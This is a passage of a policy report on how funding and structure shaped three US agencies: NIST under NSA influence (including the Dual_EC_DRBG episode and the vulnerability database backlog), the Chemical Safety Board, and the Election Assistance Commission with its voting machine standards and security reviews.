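The NSA's total budget was secret, but *Privacy on the Line* (1998), by Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, puts its unclassified computer security program at about 300 people and $40 million a year at the time of the Computer Security Act of 1987. That was about 19 times the National Bureau of Standards' computer security staff and 36 times its appropriation for that work.

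Thirty-three people could do little with the security plans. The budget office had assumed about 10,000 plans, each needing two and a half days of review by the bureau, the NSA and the White House budget office, for a total of 25,000 working days, or roughly 100 people for a year. GAO's *Computer Security* (1990) found that the planning and review process did little to strengthen security. Agency officials thought it had only made managers more aware of the subject. Agencies had to pay for detailed technical help from NIST.

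### The 1989 memorandum

In March 1989 the directors of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how they would carry out the act. It created a Technical Working Group of six people, three from each agency, which worked like this:

1. NIST brought its plans for technical security methods to the group before making them public.
2. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of commerce and defense.
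3. The dispute could then go to the president through the National Security Council.
4. NIST could not act on the matter until someone had resolved it.

NIST also agreed to ask for the NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic algorithms, and to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without rechecking them. Under the act, NIST was to consult the NSA when NIST saw a need, and a president who overruled NIST had to tell Congress. The memorandum let the NSA delay a project before anyone outside the two agencies knew about it.

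GAO objected to the memorandum within weeks. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, testimony to a House subcommittee, said the NSA retained an influence that "the act was designed to diminish". NIST replied that the review covered only proposed research, not finished standards. Socolar answered that the NSA could still seriously delay a project NIST thought worthwhile.

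The NSA had a serious argument for early review. Once NIST publicly proposed a strong encryption method, foreign governments and criminals could use it even if the president later vetoed it. Officials from both agencies pointed out that no president had ever used the veto, and took this as a sign that the agencies were working well together. But a president would have no reason to use it if the NSA had already settled its objections in the working group. In December 1989 the agencies sent Congress a letter clarifying the memorandum, but the memorandum itself was unchanged when OTA reviewed it in 1994.

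### A signature standard that could not encrypt

The working group's main product was the Digital Signature Standard. In public-key cryptography each user has two matched keys, one private and one public. The user signs a document with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Some methods, including the best known, RSA, can also encrypt, so two strangers can send each other a secret key over an open network.

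The bureau first asked for public-key algorithms in 1982, and the company that owned RSA was willing to negotiate. According to GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993), which relied on an internal NIST memo from 1987, the bureau dropped the project because the NSA asked it to.

NIST tried again in 1989, this time through the working group. Its members preferred RSA because it could both sign and encrypt. Seven months after NIST's first request, the NSA presented its own work on the candidates and left RSA out. The NSA then developed an algorithm that could sign but not encrypt, and NIST proposed it as the federal standard in August 1991.

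Most of the private companies and individuals who commented opposed the proposed signature standard. IBM, Apple, Lotus and Microsoft already had licenses for RSA, so they would have to support one system for the government and another for everyone else. The new method also appeared slower at verifying signatures, which matters because a person signs a check once but banks may verify the signature many times. That December, the advisory board created by the 1987 act voted to tell NIST's director that the standard had grave problems. NIST agreed to allow longer keys, and the Commerce Department approved the standard in May 1994, almost 12 years after the bureau's first request.

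OTA attributed much of the delay between 1982 and 1989 to the NSA's concerns, and it concluded that the standard was part of a strategy to slow the spread of encryption that the government could not break. Patents also caused delay, because RSA was patented and NIST wanted a method that anyone could use for free, and patent disputes held up the final stage.

In 1989 NIST also wanted to write a standard for generating unpredictable DES keys. The NSA disapproved and withheld its help, and NIST gave up. According to a NIST memo, the NSA's chief concern was that the standard would help private companies protect themselves better. The NSA offered to generate the keys for federal agencies itself.

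GAO concluded that NIST had followed the NSA's lead on certain cryptographic standards. A NIST representative told GAO investigators that NIST lacked the resources to develop and evaluate algorithms alone. OTA found that events since the act had "not convincingly demonstrated NIST's leadership".

### The random number generator

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published four recommended methods of generating random numbers. The NSA had supplied one, called Dual_EC_DRBG, which was much slower than the other three.

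The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve common in cryptography. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that a secret number could link the two points. Whoever chose the points might know that number, which would let them predict the generator's future output after seeing about 32 bytes of it. NIST left the generator in its recommendation.

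In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a program that aimed, among other things, to influence commercial products and encryption standards to help it read protected data. The *Times* reported that the NSA had become the sole editor of the 2006 standard. That month NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the method from its draft revision of the standard. Nobody has published the secret number, so the back door is still an inference, though a widely accepted one.

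NIST then asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine how it made cryptographic standards. The committee consulted a panel of experts that included Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors. Its July 2014 report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, included NIST's account of the failure. NIST said that people had raised the problem several times while the team was writing the standard, but that the team's response was too weak. It blamed its trust in the NSA's technical expertise, a drafting group that paid too little attention to outsiders, and informal record-keeping.

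The committee recommended that NIST employ more cryptographers and consult outside ones more. It accepted that NIST would go on asking the NSA for advice, but wanted the agency to be able to judge that advice and reject it when necessary. The review is good evidence that NIST depended on the NSA, but weaker evidence that a shortage of staff caused this failure, because someone had spotted the flaw and the team deferred to the NSA anyway.

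### Money or expertise

The NSA might have dominated NIST whatever NIST's budget, since its advantage was partly in knowledge that no appropriation could have bought. In the 1970s it suggested changes to the DES encryption algorithm that outsiders suspected were a trick. In 1990 two academics discovered a powerful way of attacking such algorithms, and the changes turned out to have strengthened DES against it. One of the IBM designers then revealed that the team had known of the attack by 1974, as the NSA presumably had too, so a larger NIST would still have been about 16 years behind.

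The NSA also had the White House's support. In 1990 the NSA offered NIST a system in which the government could obtain a copy of every user's key. NIST rejected it because the algorithm was secret and could not run in ordinary software. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered NIST to go ahead with it. NIST estimated that holding the keys would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run, which was two and a half times its computer security budget for 1994. NIST's staff had been able to judge the proposal and had known in 1989 that they wanted RSA, but they lacked the authority to insist.

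The Office of Technology Assessment thought more money could make NIST "a more equal partner", at least in putting standards into use. On cryptography, it thought Congress would also have to give clear policy guidance and check that the agencies followed it.

But the gap in expertise proved less permanent than Kammer had suggested. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for DES. It received 15 usable entries, let the competitors attack each other's designs in public, and in 2000 chose one by two Belgians. The NSA reviewed the finalists but did not design the winner, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard and is now used almost everywhere. NIST got years of expert work for little money. By then, though, the government was giving up trying to restrict strong encryption, so the NSA had less reason to resist.

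These cases partly support the claim that an underfunded body comes to rely on a better-funded one. NIST needed the NSA's help because its budget was small, but the memorandum and the White House also made that help hard to refuse. More money would probably have made the most difference to work in which the NSA had little interest. People at OTA's workshops complained that NIST was slow to produce useful standards and guidance of all kinds, and companies thought its limited resources kept it from doing work that would help them.

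### The vulnerability database

NIST's National Vulnerability Database takes entries from a public list of software flaws and adds a severity score, the type of flaw and the products affected. Security teams and their scanning tools use these details to decide what to fix first. On 12 February 2024, NIST's analysts almost completely stopped adding them.

VulnCheck, a security company, found that NIST had not analyzed 11,885 (93%) of the 12,720 new flaws added to the database between that date and late May. By 21 September the backlog had grown to 18,358, or 72% of the flaws added since February.

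NIST attributed the slowdown to a growing number of flaws and "a change in interagency support". Press reports linked that change to the end of funding from the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. If the reports were right, NIST was still paying for part of its security work with other agencies' money, as it had in the early 1990s. Congress also cut NIST's overall budget by about 12% that year, but not until March, after the slowdown had begun.

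In May 2024 NIST got the work moving again by hiring a contractor for less than $1 million. It promised to clear the backlog by the end of September but missed that date. By March 2025 it was working at about its old speed, but the number of new flaws had risen by 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still growing. New flaws rose from about 18,000 a year in 2020 to about 48,000 in 2025.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyze every flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or that NIST classes as critical. Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST does not routinely add its own details. It also moved the remaining backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

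## The Chemical Safety Board, created in 1990 and opened in 1998

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, usually called the Chemical Safety Board, started with no staff, whereas the standards agency already had some computer security staff when Congress gave it new duties. President George H. W. Bush signed the law creating the board, the Clean Air Act Amendments, in November 1990.

### What the 1990 act required

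In 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed more than 2,000 people outright. The company ran similar plants in the United States that used the same chemical. *America's Industrial Accident Investigators* (Johnson 2017) describes how Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat who feared an American Bhopal, steered the provision creating the board through Congress as part of a much larger clean air bill.

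The act gave the board three main duties, which Wood (1999), in *Chemical Safety Board*, set out for a Senate subcommittee on behalf of GAO:

1. Investigate any accidental release of hazardous chemicals that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial property damage, and report on the probable cause.
2. Recommend ways to make such releases rarer or less harmful.
3. Write regulations on how companies must report releases.

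The board cannot fine a company or order it to change anything. Its influence depends on the quality of its reports and on whether other people act on them.

Congress modeled the board on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane and train crashes but does not regulate airlines or railroads. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) both regulate chemical plants. If either agency investigates an explosion, it may have to ask whether its own rules were too weak or its own inspectors missed something. Before the board existed, Johnson wrote in Undark, either the regulator or the employer investigated, and either might have been at fault. Congress therefore made the board's investigations completely independent of EPA's and OSHA's rulemaking, inspection and enforcement, according to the Chemical Safety Board.

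The act also limited White House control of the board. No executive official may direct its activities, and it must send its budget request to Congress and the president's budget office at the same time.

### Seven years without money

Neither Bush nor his successor, Bill Clinton, supported funding the board. The Senate confirmed its first members in 1994, but they had no agency to run. The Clinton administration objected that the board would duplicate the work of EPA and OSHA, which already had inspectors and engineers. In January 1995 it asked the two agencies to investigate major chemical accidents jointly in the board's place. Bush's reasons are harder to establish, but any president had grounds to dislike an executive body that he could not direct and whose budget requests he could not stop.

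The joint arrangement was three months old when a chemical blender overheated at the Napp Technologies plant in Lodi, New Jersey, on 21 April 1995. Water had probably gotten into a mixture that reacts violently with it. Jim Gannon smelled rotten eggs when he arrived for work. He and a colleague, Buster McKenzie, both offered to go into the process room, and McKenzie won the argument. The explosion killed McKenzie and four other workers and badly burned Gannon, who was waiting in the hallway.

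EPA and OSHA published their joint report on Napp in October 1997, two and a half years after the explosion. The new board later finished its first investigation in nine months. This compares only one case from each, and the regulators had other accidents to handle, but it gives little support to the argument that the board was unnecessary.

By the time that report appeared, Congress had agreed to give the board $4 million for fiscal 1998. Johnson attributes the money to pressure from New Jersey residents, unions, the governor and the state's members of Congress after the Napp accident. An accident alone would probably not have been enough, since an average of 127 chemical incidents a year killed someone in the United States between 1987 and 1996. Napp was different because it happened near the home of the senator who had created the board and who sat on the committee that could fund it.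 Even so, the money took more than two years to arrive.

The confirmed members also asked for money themselves, requesting $7 million for a staff of 29 and a $1 million emergency fund for years with unusually many accidents in the Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1998* (1997). They wanted to take the money from Superfund, the federal account for cleaning up toxic waste sites. They also asked Congress to restart their five-year terms from the date of the appropriation, because the terms had been running while they had nothing to do. Congress provided half the money they requested.

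### Opening with four people

The board opened on 5 January 1998 with four people, including its chairman, Paul Hill, in four small offices. They rented furniture, borrowed technical experts from other agencies and paid contractors to do most of the administrative work. On 7 January, explosions at the Sierra Chemical Company's plant in Mustang, Nevada, killed four workers, and the board began its first investigation.

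The board's inexperience cost it money immediately. On 9 January it wrote to Battelle, a research contractor, authorizing work on the explosion before anyone had signed a contract. The board had hired Battelle directly, without competition and at higher rates, though its officials thought they were dealing with a government laboratory that Battelle ran. They had expected to pay about $250,000 and paid $410,000, a tenth of the year's budget. More than a year later the board still had no written procedures for awarding contracts.

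The Sierra report, published that September, made 16 recommendations. Nevada soon wrote several of them into law, including more frequent inspections of explosives plants and safety training in languages the workers understood.

Other work went much more slowly. The board's early plans, which Wood compared with its results, allow a rough test of how much a shortage of money was to blame:

| | Planned | Result by 30 March 1999 |
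|---|---|---|
| Money, fiscal 1998 | $4 million | $4 million |
| Money, fiscal 1999 | $7 million | $6.5 million |
| Investigations, fiscal 1998 | 5 to 10 | 5 begun |
| Investigations, fiscal 1999 | 13 to 19 | 6 begun, then a freeze |
| Time to finish one | 6 months | 9 and 11 months |

The board had also begun 23 "reviews", cheaper studies done from documents without a field visit. It had closed six without a report and had not started drafting reports for 14 others. In mid-March 1999 it stopped accepting new investigations for the rest of the fiscal year, which ended in September.

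### How far money explains the slow start

The board received all the money its plan assumed for the first year and 93% for the second, so a shortfall against the plan explains little of why it began so few investigations. Board officials responded that their 1999 targets depended on the $8.2 million they had formally requested. The board received 79% of that amount but began fewer than half as many investigations as the low end of its target range, though it stopped opening new ones halfway through the year.

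Much of the trouble came from how the board divided its staff. In February 1999 it had 24 people, including board members, but only four were investigators, each handling two or three investigations and five or six reviews. It also had four people in external relations and three lawyers. At the transportation board, 40% of the staff were investigators and about 5% worked on legal and public affairs. With the same share of investigators, the Chemical Safety Board would have had nine or ten without adding staff.

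That comparison is a little unfair to a new agency, because even a tiny one needs a lawyer and someone to run its computers. But the board planned to keep the same balance as it grew. It asked for $12.5 million for fiscal 2000, which would have paid for 60 people, only 13 of them investigators. Another 18 would have worked in external relations and legal affairs.

Eight large contracts had cost the board about $3 million, and GAO judged that only a third of that directly supported investigations. The board had committed $231,000 to a website and $160,000 to a video about itself. Hill defended this kind of spending, arguing that the board could never investigate more than a few accidents, so it had to spread what it learned, and that Congress had asked it to do more than investigate.

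Two of the board's problems came from Congress. The transportation board may accept unpaid help from outside organizations, but the Chemical Safety Board had no such exception to the ban on volunteers and had to ask for one. Because of its late start, it also had to hire staff, find offices and write its first procedures while accidents were already waiting to be investigated. Lautenberg told colleagues in 1999 that the underfunding might be unavoidable in a new agency but could not last much longer.

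The president's budget proposed $7.5 million for the board for fiscal 2000, $5 million less than the board wanted. The Senate subcommittee that funded the board was more worried that the board's costs, especially salaries, would grow too fast, and had asked GAO to examine them. GAO advised the board to work out what it could do at several levels of funding and to consider being more selective about the accidents it investigated, but did not say how much money it should get.

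### The fight over who ran the board

In January 2000 the other members forced Hill to resign as chairman, though he kept his seat. On 12 April the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Christopher Bond, a Missouri Republican, told the members to settle their differences and finish more investigations. "If this doesn't happen," he said, "I will advocate disbanding this agency."

By then the board had completed three investigations in more than two years. It had published nothing since June 1999 and accepted no new cases since March 1999. It was not investigating a March 2000 explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, that killed one worker and injured many others. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reported that three of the board's 24 staff had left since January.

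Hill told his colleagues that their management was "dysfunctional, unethical and destructive" and said Congress was taking seriously an allegation that people had slowed investigations to discredit him. The other three members accused him of mismanagement. Andrea Taylor, who spoke for them, admitted that the infighting had delayed reports but thought Hill had done more damage by taking on more cases than the board could handle. A former investigator, Valerie Barnes, submitted testimony that managers had pressed investigators to change findings, but withdrew it when senior officials she had criticized threatened to sue.

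Money was not the main problem in this period, whether or not those accusations were true. The board published no reports for at least ten months, even though its funding had not fallen. Congress had contributed to the board's problems by not clearly dividing power between the chairman and the other members in the 1990 act. The Justice Department had to issue an opinion on the question in June 2000.

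Bond did not carry out his threat, and the board recovered. By 2002 it had completed a large survey of accidents like the one at Napp. But a similar dispute arose more than a decade later, when the board's budget was steady at around $11 million. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012, the chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, wanted the United States to adopt the European "safety case" system, in which a company must show the regulator that its plant is safe. Some members thought this went too far. One member quit, some staff complained to Congress about the board's management, and a House committee investigated. The White House asked Moure-Eraso to resign and announced his resignation in March 2015.

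Vacancies, which more funding could not have fixed, have also caused delays. From May 2020 until early 2022, the board had one member out of five because presidents and the Senate had not filled the other seats.

### A reporting rule 29 years late

The board's third duty under the 1990 act was to write a rule requiring companies to report accidental releases. This duty was by far the cheapest and took the longest, and the act set no deadline for it. In its early years the board assembled accident data from five other federal databases, partly to help it decide what to include in the rule. GAO recommended in 2008 that the board issue the rule. In 2009 the board asked the public how to write it, then did not pursue it for a decade.

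Environmental groups from Texas and Louisiana and an organization representing public employees sued in 2017 over the board's failure to issue a rule on reporting accidental chemical releases. In *Air Alliance Houston v. Chemical Safety Board* (2019), Judge Amit Mehta of the federal trial court in Washington ruled that the delay was unreasonable and gave the board 12 months to issue the rule. The board had cited its small budget, an argument courts often accept in cases about agency delay. Mehta answered that an agency without the money to carry out a duty should ask Congress to remove that duty.

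The board published the rule in February 2020. A company must now report a release within eight hours if the release kills or seriously injures someone or causes at least $1 million in property damage. EPA enforces the requirement.

Once a court ordered it to, the board wrote the rule in about a year without any large new appropriation, so a shortage of money can't explain most of the 29-year delay. It can explain the first seven years, when the board had no staff, and perhaps the next few, when it had barely two dozen people. After that the board had other priorities. It could learn of big explosions from the news and other agencies, and a rule would bring more reports of accidents that it lacked the resources to investigate. This was a reasonable way to ration staff, but the board had no legal right to make that choice, and without the rule nobody had a reliable count of serious chemical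 accidents. In 2002 board members told a public hearing that their figure of 108 deaths in 20 years from one type of accident was probably too low because no decent database existed.

### How many accidents the board investigates

The act directs the board to investigate every serious release, but the board has never come close to doing so. In 2017 Johnson wrote that about 250 accidents a year could qualify and that the board had investigated more than 90 since 1998. A year later, in *Undark*, he gave the figures as about 200 accidents a year and more than 130 investigations. The two counts of investigations probably differ in what they include.

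Over roughly 20 years, those counts come to between four and seven investigations a year, or 2% to 3% of the accidents that qualified. There is a better figure for accidents involving runaway chemical reactions. The board identified 249 of them between 2002 and 2006 and had the resources to investigate 12, or about 5%. The overall share was probably between 2% and 5%, with the lower end more likely.

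Lack of money clearly explains most of this. The agency spent $11 million a year and did five or six investigations, or about $2 million per investigation, including the cost of its other work. At that rate, 200 investigations a year would cost about $400 million, four times the roughly $100 million that the transportation board received. Better management might have doubled the number of investigations, but the share investigated would still have been below 10%.

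The board also may not need to investigate every accident. Engineers already understand the causes of many of them, and would learn less from a tenth report on dust explosions than from the first. AllGov's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)* describes how the board responded to a 2008 GAO report by adding short assessments of smaller accidents, which it could use in wider studies. But the law is still written as if the board could investigate every accident, so it is easy to show that the board is failing.

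The White House now puts the board's output at risk for a different reason, but investigators were still finishing cases in 2026. In September the board published its report on a June 2025 explosion that did $95 million in damage at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) summarizes the board's findings that someone opened valves by mistake and flammable gas flowed back into a furnace. The report took about 15 months, compared with the six months the board had planned for in 1997.

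### Recommendations that nobody had to follow

A larger budget would not have made others act on the board's findings. In 2002 the board completed a survey that linked runaway reactions to at least 167 accidents over 20 years. The board recommended that OSHA and EPA tighten their rules, but by 2017 neither had done so.

OSHA had begun work on such a rule after Napp and put it on its formal agenda in the last months of the Clinton administration, but the George W. Bush administration took it off. In 2010 David Michaels, President Obama's head of OSHA, said the agency lacked the resources to write it. This shortage of money was at OSHA, while the unfunded duty belonged to the Chemical Safety Board, so fully funding the board would not have fixed it.

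Michaels later told Johnson that such a safety rule takes years and costs millions of dollars in studies. Eric Frumin, a union safety official who had represented the Napp workers, thought OSHA could finish one in a couple of years if political leaders backed it. California's experience offers some support for Frumin's view. After the Richmond fire, the governor ordered a review, and in 2017, five years later, the state overhauled its refinery safety rules along the lines the board had proposed. It also hired more refinery inspectors. But California had only 15 refineries, and OSHA would have had to write a rule for the whole country.

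Companies can also ignore the board. In October 2026 it announced that Yenkin-Majestic, the owner of an Ohio resin plant where an explosion killed a worker in 2021, had not acted on its recommendations. Yenkin-Majestic had not answered the board's letters, including one sent after the company pleaded guilty to a federal crime over the explosion, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations After Fatal 2021 Ohio* (2026).

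The main argument for keeping the board is that companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of the more than 1,000 recommendations it has made.

### Six proposals to close the board

President Trump has asked Congress to abolish the board in every budget he has proposed, for fiscal years 2018 to 2021 and for 2026 and 2027. According to The Vindicator's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*, the White House argues that the board duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA and that closing it would shrink the government. The Clinton administration had made the same objection about duplication.

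Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, gave the usual argument for a separate board. OSHA and EPA mostly investigate whether a company broke an existing rule, while the board investigates why the accident happened, which may involve tired workers, postponed maintenance or a hazard that no rule covers. The regulators could in principle learn to do the same. They had the chance between 1995 and 1997, but Congress then decided to fund a separate board.

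Congress has refused every proposal to close the Chemical Safety Board. For fiscal 2026, President Trump requested only enough money to shut it down. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reported that the House initially allocated $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and that the final law provided $14 million. The bill, which also funded much larger agencies, passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026.

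That was $400,000 less than in each of the previous two years. In a note to clients, *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*, the law firm King & Spalding expected the cut to make little difference to the companies the board investigates. The law also limits the board to three career senior executives and makes EPA's inspector general responsible for auditing it. Both conditions date from earlier budgets.

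After inflation, $14 million in 2026 buys slightly less than $11 million did in 2017. Hill wanted $12.5 million for 2000, about $24 million in today's money, and hoped to have 60 employees by the end of that year. The board now has fewer than 50.

Frumin described disasters as the board's "lifeline", each one bringing temporary support. Napp fits that description, but the later budgets fit it less well. A dust explosion killed 14 people at a Georgia sugar refinery in 2008, and 15,000 people sought medical help after the Richmond fire in 2012, yet the board's budget had not passed $11 million by 2018. Accidents seem to help keep the board open without making it much bigger. Some of its support also does not depend on the latest accident. In 2025, members of the National Society of Professional Engineers sent Congress nearly 700 messages asking it to fund the board.

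The board's fiscal 2027 budget is unsettled. In April 2026 a chemical leak killed two workers at the Ames Goldsmith plant in West Virginia, and board investigators went to the site while the president was again proposing to close the board. A House subcommittee's bill gave the board $8 million, a cut of $6 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*. But the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) lists the board among the agencies that would get the same funding as in 2026 under the version the full committee reported on 5 June. Either the committee restored the money or one of the summaries is wrong. If the committee did restore it, the West Virginia deaths may have influenced the decision.

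The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the bill on 12 November. The board is funded until 11 December by a continuing resolution, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend to 19 March 2027. The amendment contains GAO's 2027 budget and funds veterans' programs for the full year, but the Chemical Safety Board would have to wait until spring to learn its own budget.

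## Voting machine standards after the 2002 election law

Congress funded new voting machines faster than it funded their oversight. The Help America Vote Act, which President George W. Bush signed in October 2002, offered states billions of dollars for new machines and other election improvements. It also created the Election Assistance Commission to write standards for the machines and test them. Hundreds of counties had bought electronic machines by the time the commission certified its first voting system in 2009.

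### Why Congress acted after the 2000 election

The 2000 presidential election depended on Florida, where disputes over the count delayed the result for weeks. Many Florida counties used punch cards, and voters did not always push the small pieces of card all the way out. Investigations afterwards found problems in many other states. Mechanical lever machines, for example, could jam, and they left no paper from which officials could recover the lost votes. The Federal Election Commission, which mainly regulates campaign money, had issued voluntary standards for voting machines in 1990 but had not kept them up to date.

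Members of both parties wanted to give states money and advice but disagreed on whether to create a new agency and whether it should be able to give orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC)* (2026) describes the result as a compromise that created a new agency with very little power to compel anyone. Representative Robert Ney, an Ohio Republican and one of the law's main authors, said of the commission, "Its purpose is not to dictate solutions or hand down bureaucratic mandates."

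The commission has four seats, which the parties normally split evenly, and any major action needs three votes. It can write binding rules only on two narrow matters, a federal voter registration form and reports on registration. Its machine standards, called the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, go through several steps:

1. A technical committee chaired by the director of NIST drafts them.
2. Two advisory boards, one made up entirely of state and local election officials, review the draft, and the public can comment.
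3. The commissioners vote on whether to adopt them.
4. Private laboratories, which NIST evaluates and the commission accredits, test machines against them.
5. The commission certifies the machines that pass.

### Billions for machines and $1.2 million for the commission

The law authorized $3.65 billion in grants for equipment and other election improvements over three years. Congress appropriated $2.98 billion, or 82%, in the first two years. The law also authorized up to $10 million a year to run the commission, and Congress provided $3.2 million of a possible $20 million, or 16%, in those two years.

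| Date | Money and deadlines for states | The commission and its standards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Law authorizes $3.65 billion in grants | Law authorizes up to $10 million a year |
| Fiscal 2003 | $1.48 billion appropriated | $2 million appropriated; no commissioners |
| December 2003 | | Commissioners take office, ten months late |
| Fiscal 2004 | $1.5 billion appropriated | $1.2 million appropriated |
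| November 2004 | Deadline to replace punch cards and lever machines, unless a state has a waiver | |
| December 2005 | | First new guidelines adopted |
| January 2006 | New federal requirements for voting machines take effect | |
| February 2009 | | First voting system certified |

States could receive the first grants before the commission was in place because the law assigned those payments to the General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency. The law called for a payment program for replacing old machines within 45 days and the appointment of commissioners within 120. According to GAO's *Elections* (2005), 30 states received about $300 million to replace old machines in fiscal 2003, before any commissioner had taken office. By the end of August 2005, the government had paid states about $2.5 billion for election improvements.

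Congress appropriated $1.2 million for the commission in fiscal 2004, although President Bush had requested the full $10 million and the House had proposed $5 million. The main grant program received 1,250 times as much as the commission. The Congressional Research Service links the commission's low funding to its lack of commissioners when the fiscal year began.

The small budget slowed the commission once it opened. Commissioner Gracia Hillman reported in her July 2004 *Presentation to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights* that her agency had 13 full-time employees, including the four commissioners. It had begun hiring only in May, could afford about two new people a month, and depended on a rent waiver for its office. Its budget rose to $10.8 million in fiscal 2005, but Congress capped its staff at 22 that year and 23 the next, while the commission was writing the guidelines.

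The 2002 law also authorized $30 million for research and trials of new voting technology, but Congress provided nothing for either until fiscal 2009. It had supplied $11 million by the end of fiscal 2010.

### How many counties bought early

The most disputed voting machines were direct recording electronic machines, usually touchscreens, which store votes in computer memory. Many produced no paper record for the voter to check. The main alternative was the optical scanner, which reads paper ballots that voters mark by hand.

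Election Data Services, a consulting firm that had tracked voting equipment since 1980, counted the equipment in each county for *Almost 55 Million, or One-Third of the Nation's Voters* (2006).

| Counties using | November 2000 | November 2002 | November 2004 | November 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic machines | 309 | 547 | 631 | 1,142 |
| Optical scanners | 1,279 | 1,360 | 1,443 | 1,752 |
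| Punch cards or lever machines | 1,006 | 747 | 594 | 75 |

Between 2000 and 2006, the number of counties with electronic voting machines rose by 833, and the share of registered voters in such counties rose from 12% to 38%. All of these counties had their machines more than two years before the Election Assistance Commission certified its first system.

The law did not cause all of the switch to electronic machines. In November 2002, days after it passed, 238 more counties were using them than in 2000, so those counties must have started buying before the grants existed. The other 595 switched later, 511 of them between the 2004 and 2006 elections, when the January 2006 requirements were taking effect. Even if the commission had opened on time, it would have been too late for the early buyers.

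Smaller counties made up most of the last wave. Kimball Brace, the president of Election Data Services, warned that these counties were less likely to have the money to manage the change, and that errors are most likely the first time a place uses a new system.

### What the security tests found

Several states hired computer security experts to examine the machines they had bought or were about to buy. GAO drew on these reviews and others, more than 80 reports in all, and found serious weaknesses:

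- Some systems did not encrypt the files containing votes. In some cases another program could change the files without leaving a trace in the system's logs.
- On one touchscreen model, an attacker might be able to alter the ballot file so that a vote for one candidate counted for another.
- One manufacturer had programmed the same PIN into every supervisor card in the country.
- Reviewers picked all the locks on one model easily and had copies of its keys made at a local shop.
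- In one review, testers took control of a computer that added up a region's votes by dialing in through a modem.

In Florida, experts working with a local election supervisor showed that altered memory cards could also falsify the results of optical scanners. Officials can still recount the paper ballots that scanners read.

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, had University of California researchers test voting systems from three manufacturers. The researchers got past the security of all three. Bowen withdrew the state's approval and then restored it with conditions that sharply limited the use of two manufacturers' touchscreens.

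Election officials and manufacturers objected that reviews of this kind ignored ordinary precautions. Poll workers would probably notice a voter picking a lock, and GAO noted in 2005 that nobody had proved a case of fraud through tampering with an electronic machine. Security experts replied that an insider might change a result undetected, so the lack of proven cases was weak evidence.

The machines also failed when no one attacked them. In one North Carolina county, they kept accepting votes after their memory was full and lost more than 4,000. In Ohio, a malfunction gave one presidential candidate about 3,900 extra votes in 2004. GAO found no agreement on how widespread such problems were, partly because nobody had a full list of which models each county used.

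The Federal Election Commission had revised its voluntary standards for voting machines in 2002, and most of the systems with weak security had already passed testing by independent laboratories and received approval from the National Association of State Election Directors. But the 2002 standards were vague on security, exempted unmodified commercial software from testing, and did not require laboratories to try to break into the systems. One laboratory official told GAO that the laboratory's security testing amounted to working through a checklist.

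The 2005 guidelines would have fixed only part of this. NIST, which had a small computer security staff, reported that the guidelines would not fully cover software distribution, machine setup checks, or wireless connections. The commission's testing manual did not require break-in tests until 2021. Counties that waited for the first new guidelines would have bought machines that were better tested but not necessarily secure.

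### Why the standards came too late

Late nominations were an obvious cause. The commissioners took office in December 2003 instead of February, and by then their first guidance to states was more than a month overdue. Less than three weeks later, on 1 January 2004, states had to start meeting some of the law's requirements.

The law's schedule would probably have failed even with prompt nominations. The commissioners adopted their first guidelines two years after taking office. If they had started on time and worked at the same pace, they would have finished in February 2005, less than a year before the new machine requirements took effect. They also planned to wait 24 months before applying the guidelines, so that manufacturers could redesign their machines and laboratories could prepare. The first certified system would then have arrived in about April 2008.

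The commission took 62 months from its first day to its first certification. Even if it had opened on time, it would have had to do the same work within 35 months to certify a machine by January 2006, and sooner to leave counties time to buy the machines. Full funding might have sped up the drafting, but it is hard to say how much time more money would have saved, because some of the delay came from public comment, laboratory accreditation and manufacturers' design work.

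A different schedule would have cost nothing extra. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could set state deadlines a fixed time after the commission issues its guidance, instead of on a calendar date. That would have kept unreliable punch cards, which Congress was in a hurry to replace, in use for longer. New York in effect followed a later schedule by missing its deadline. All 62 of its counties still used lever machines in November 2006, which left no paper to recount.

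### A weak mandate and reluctant states

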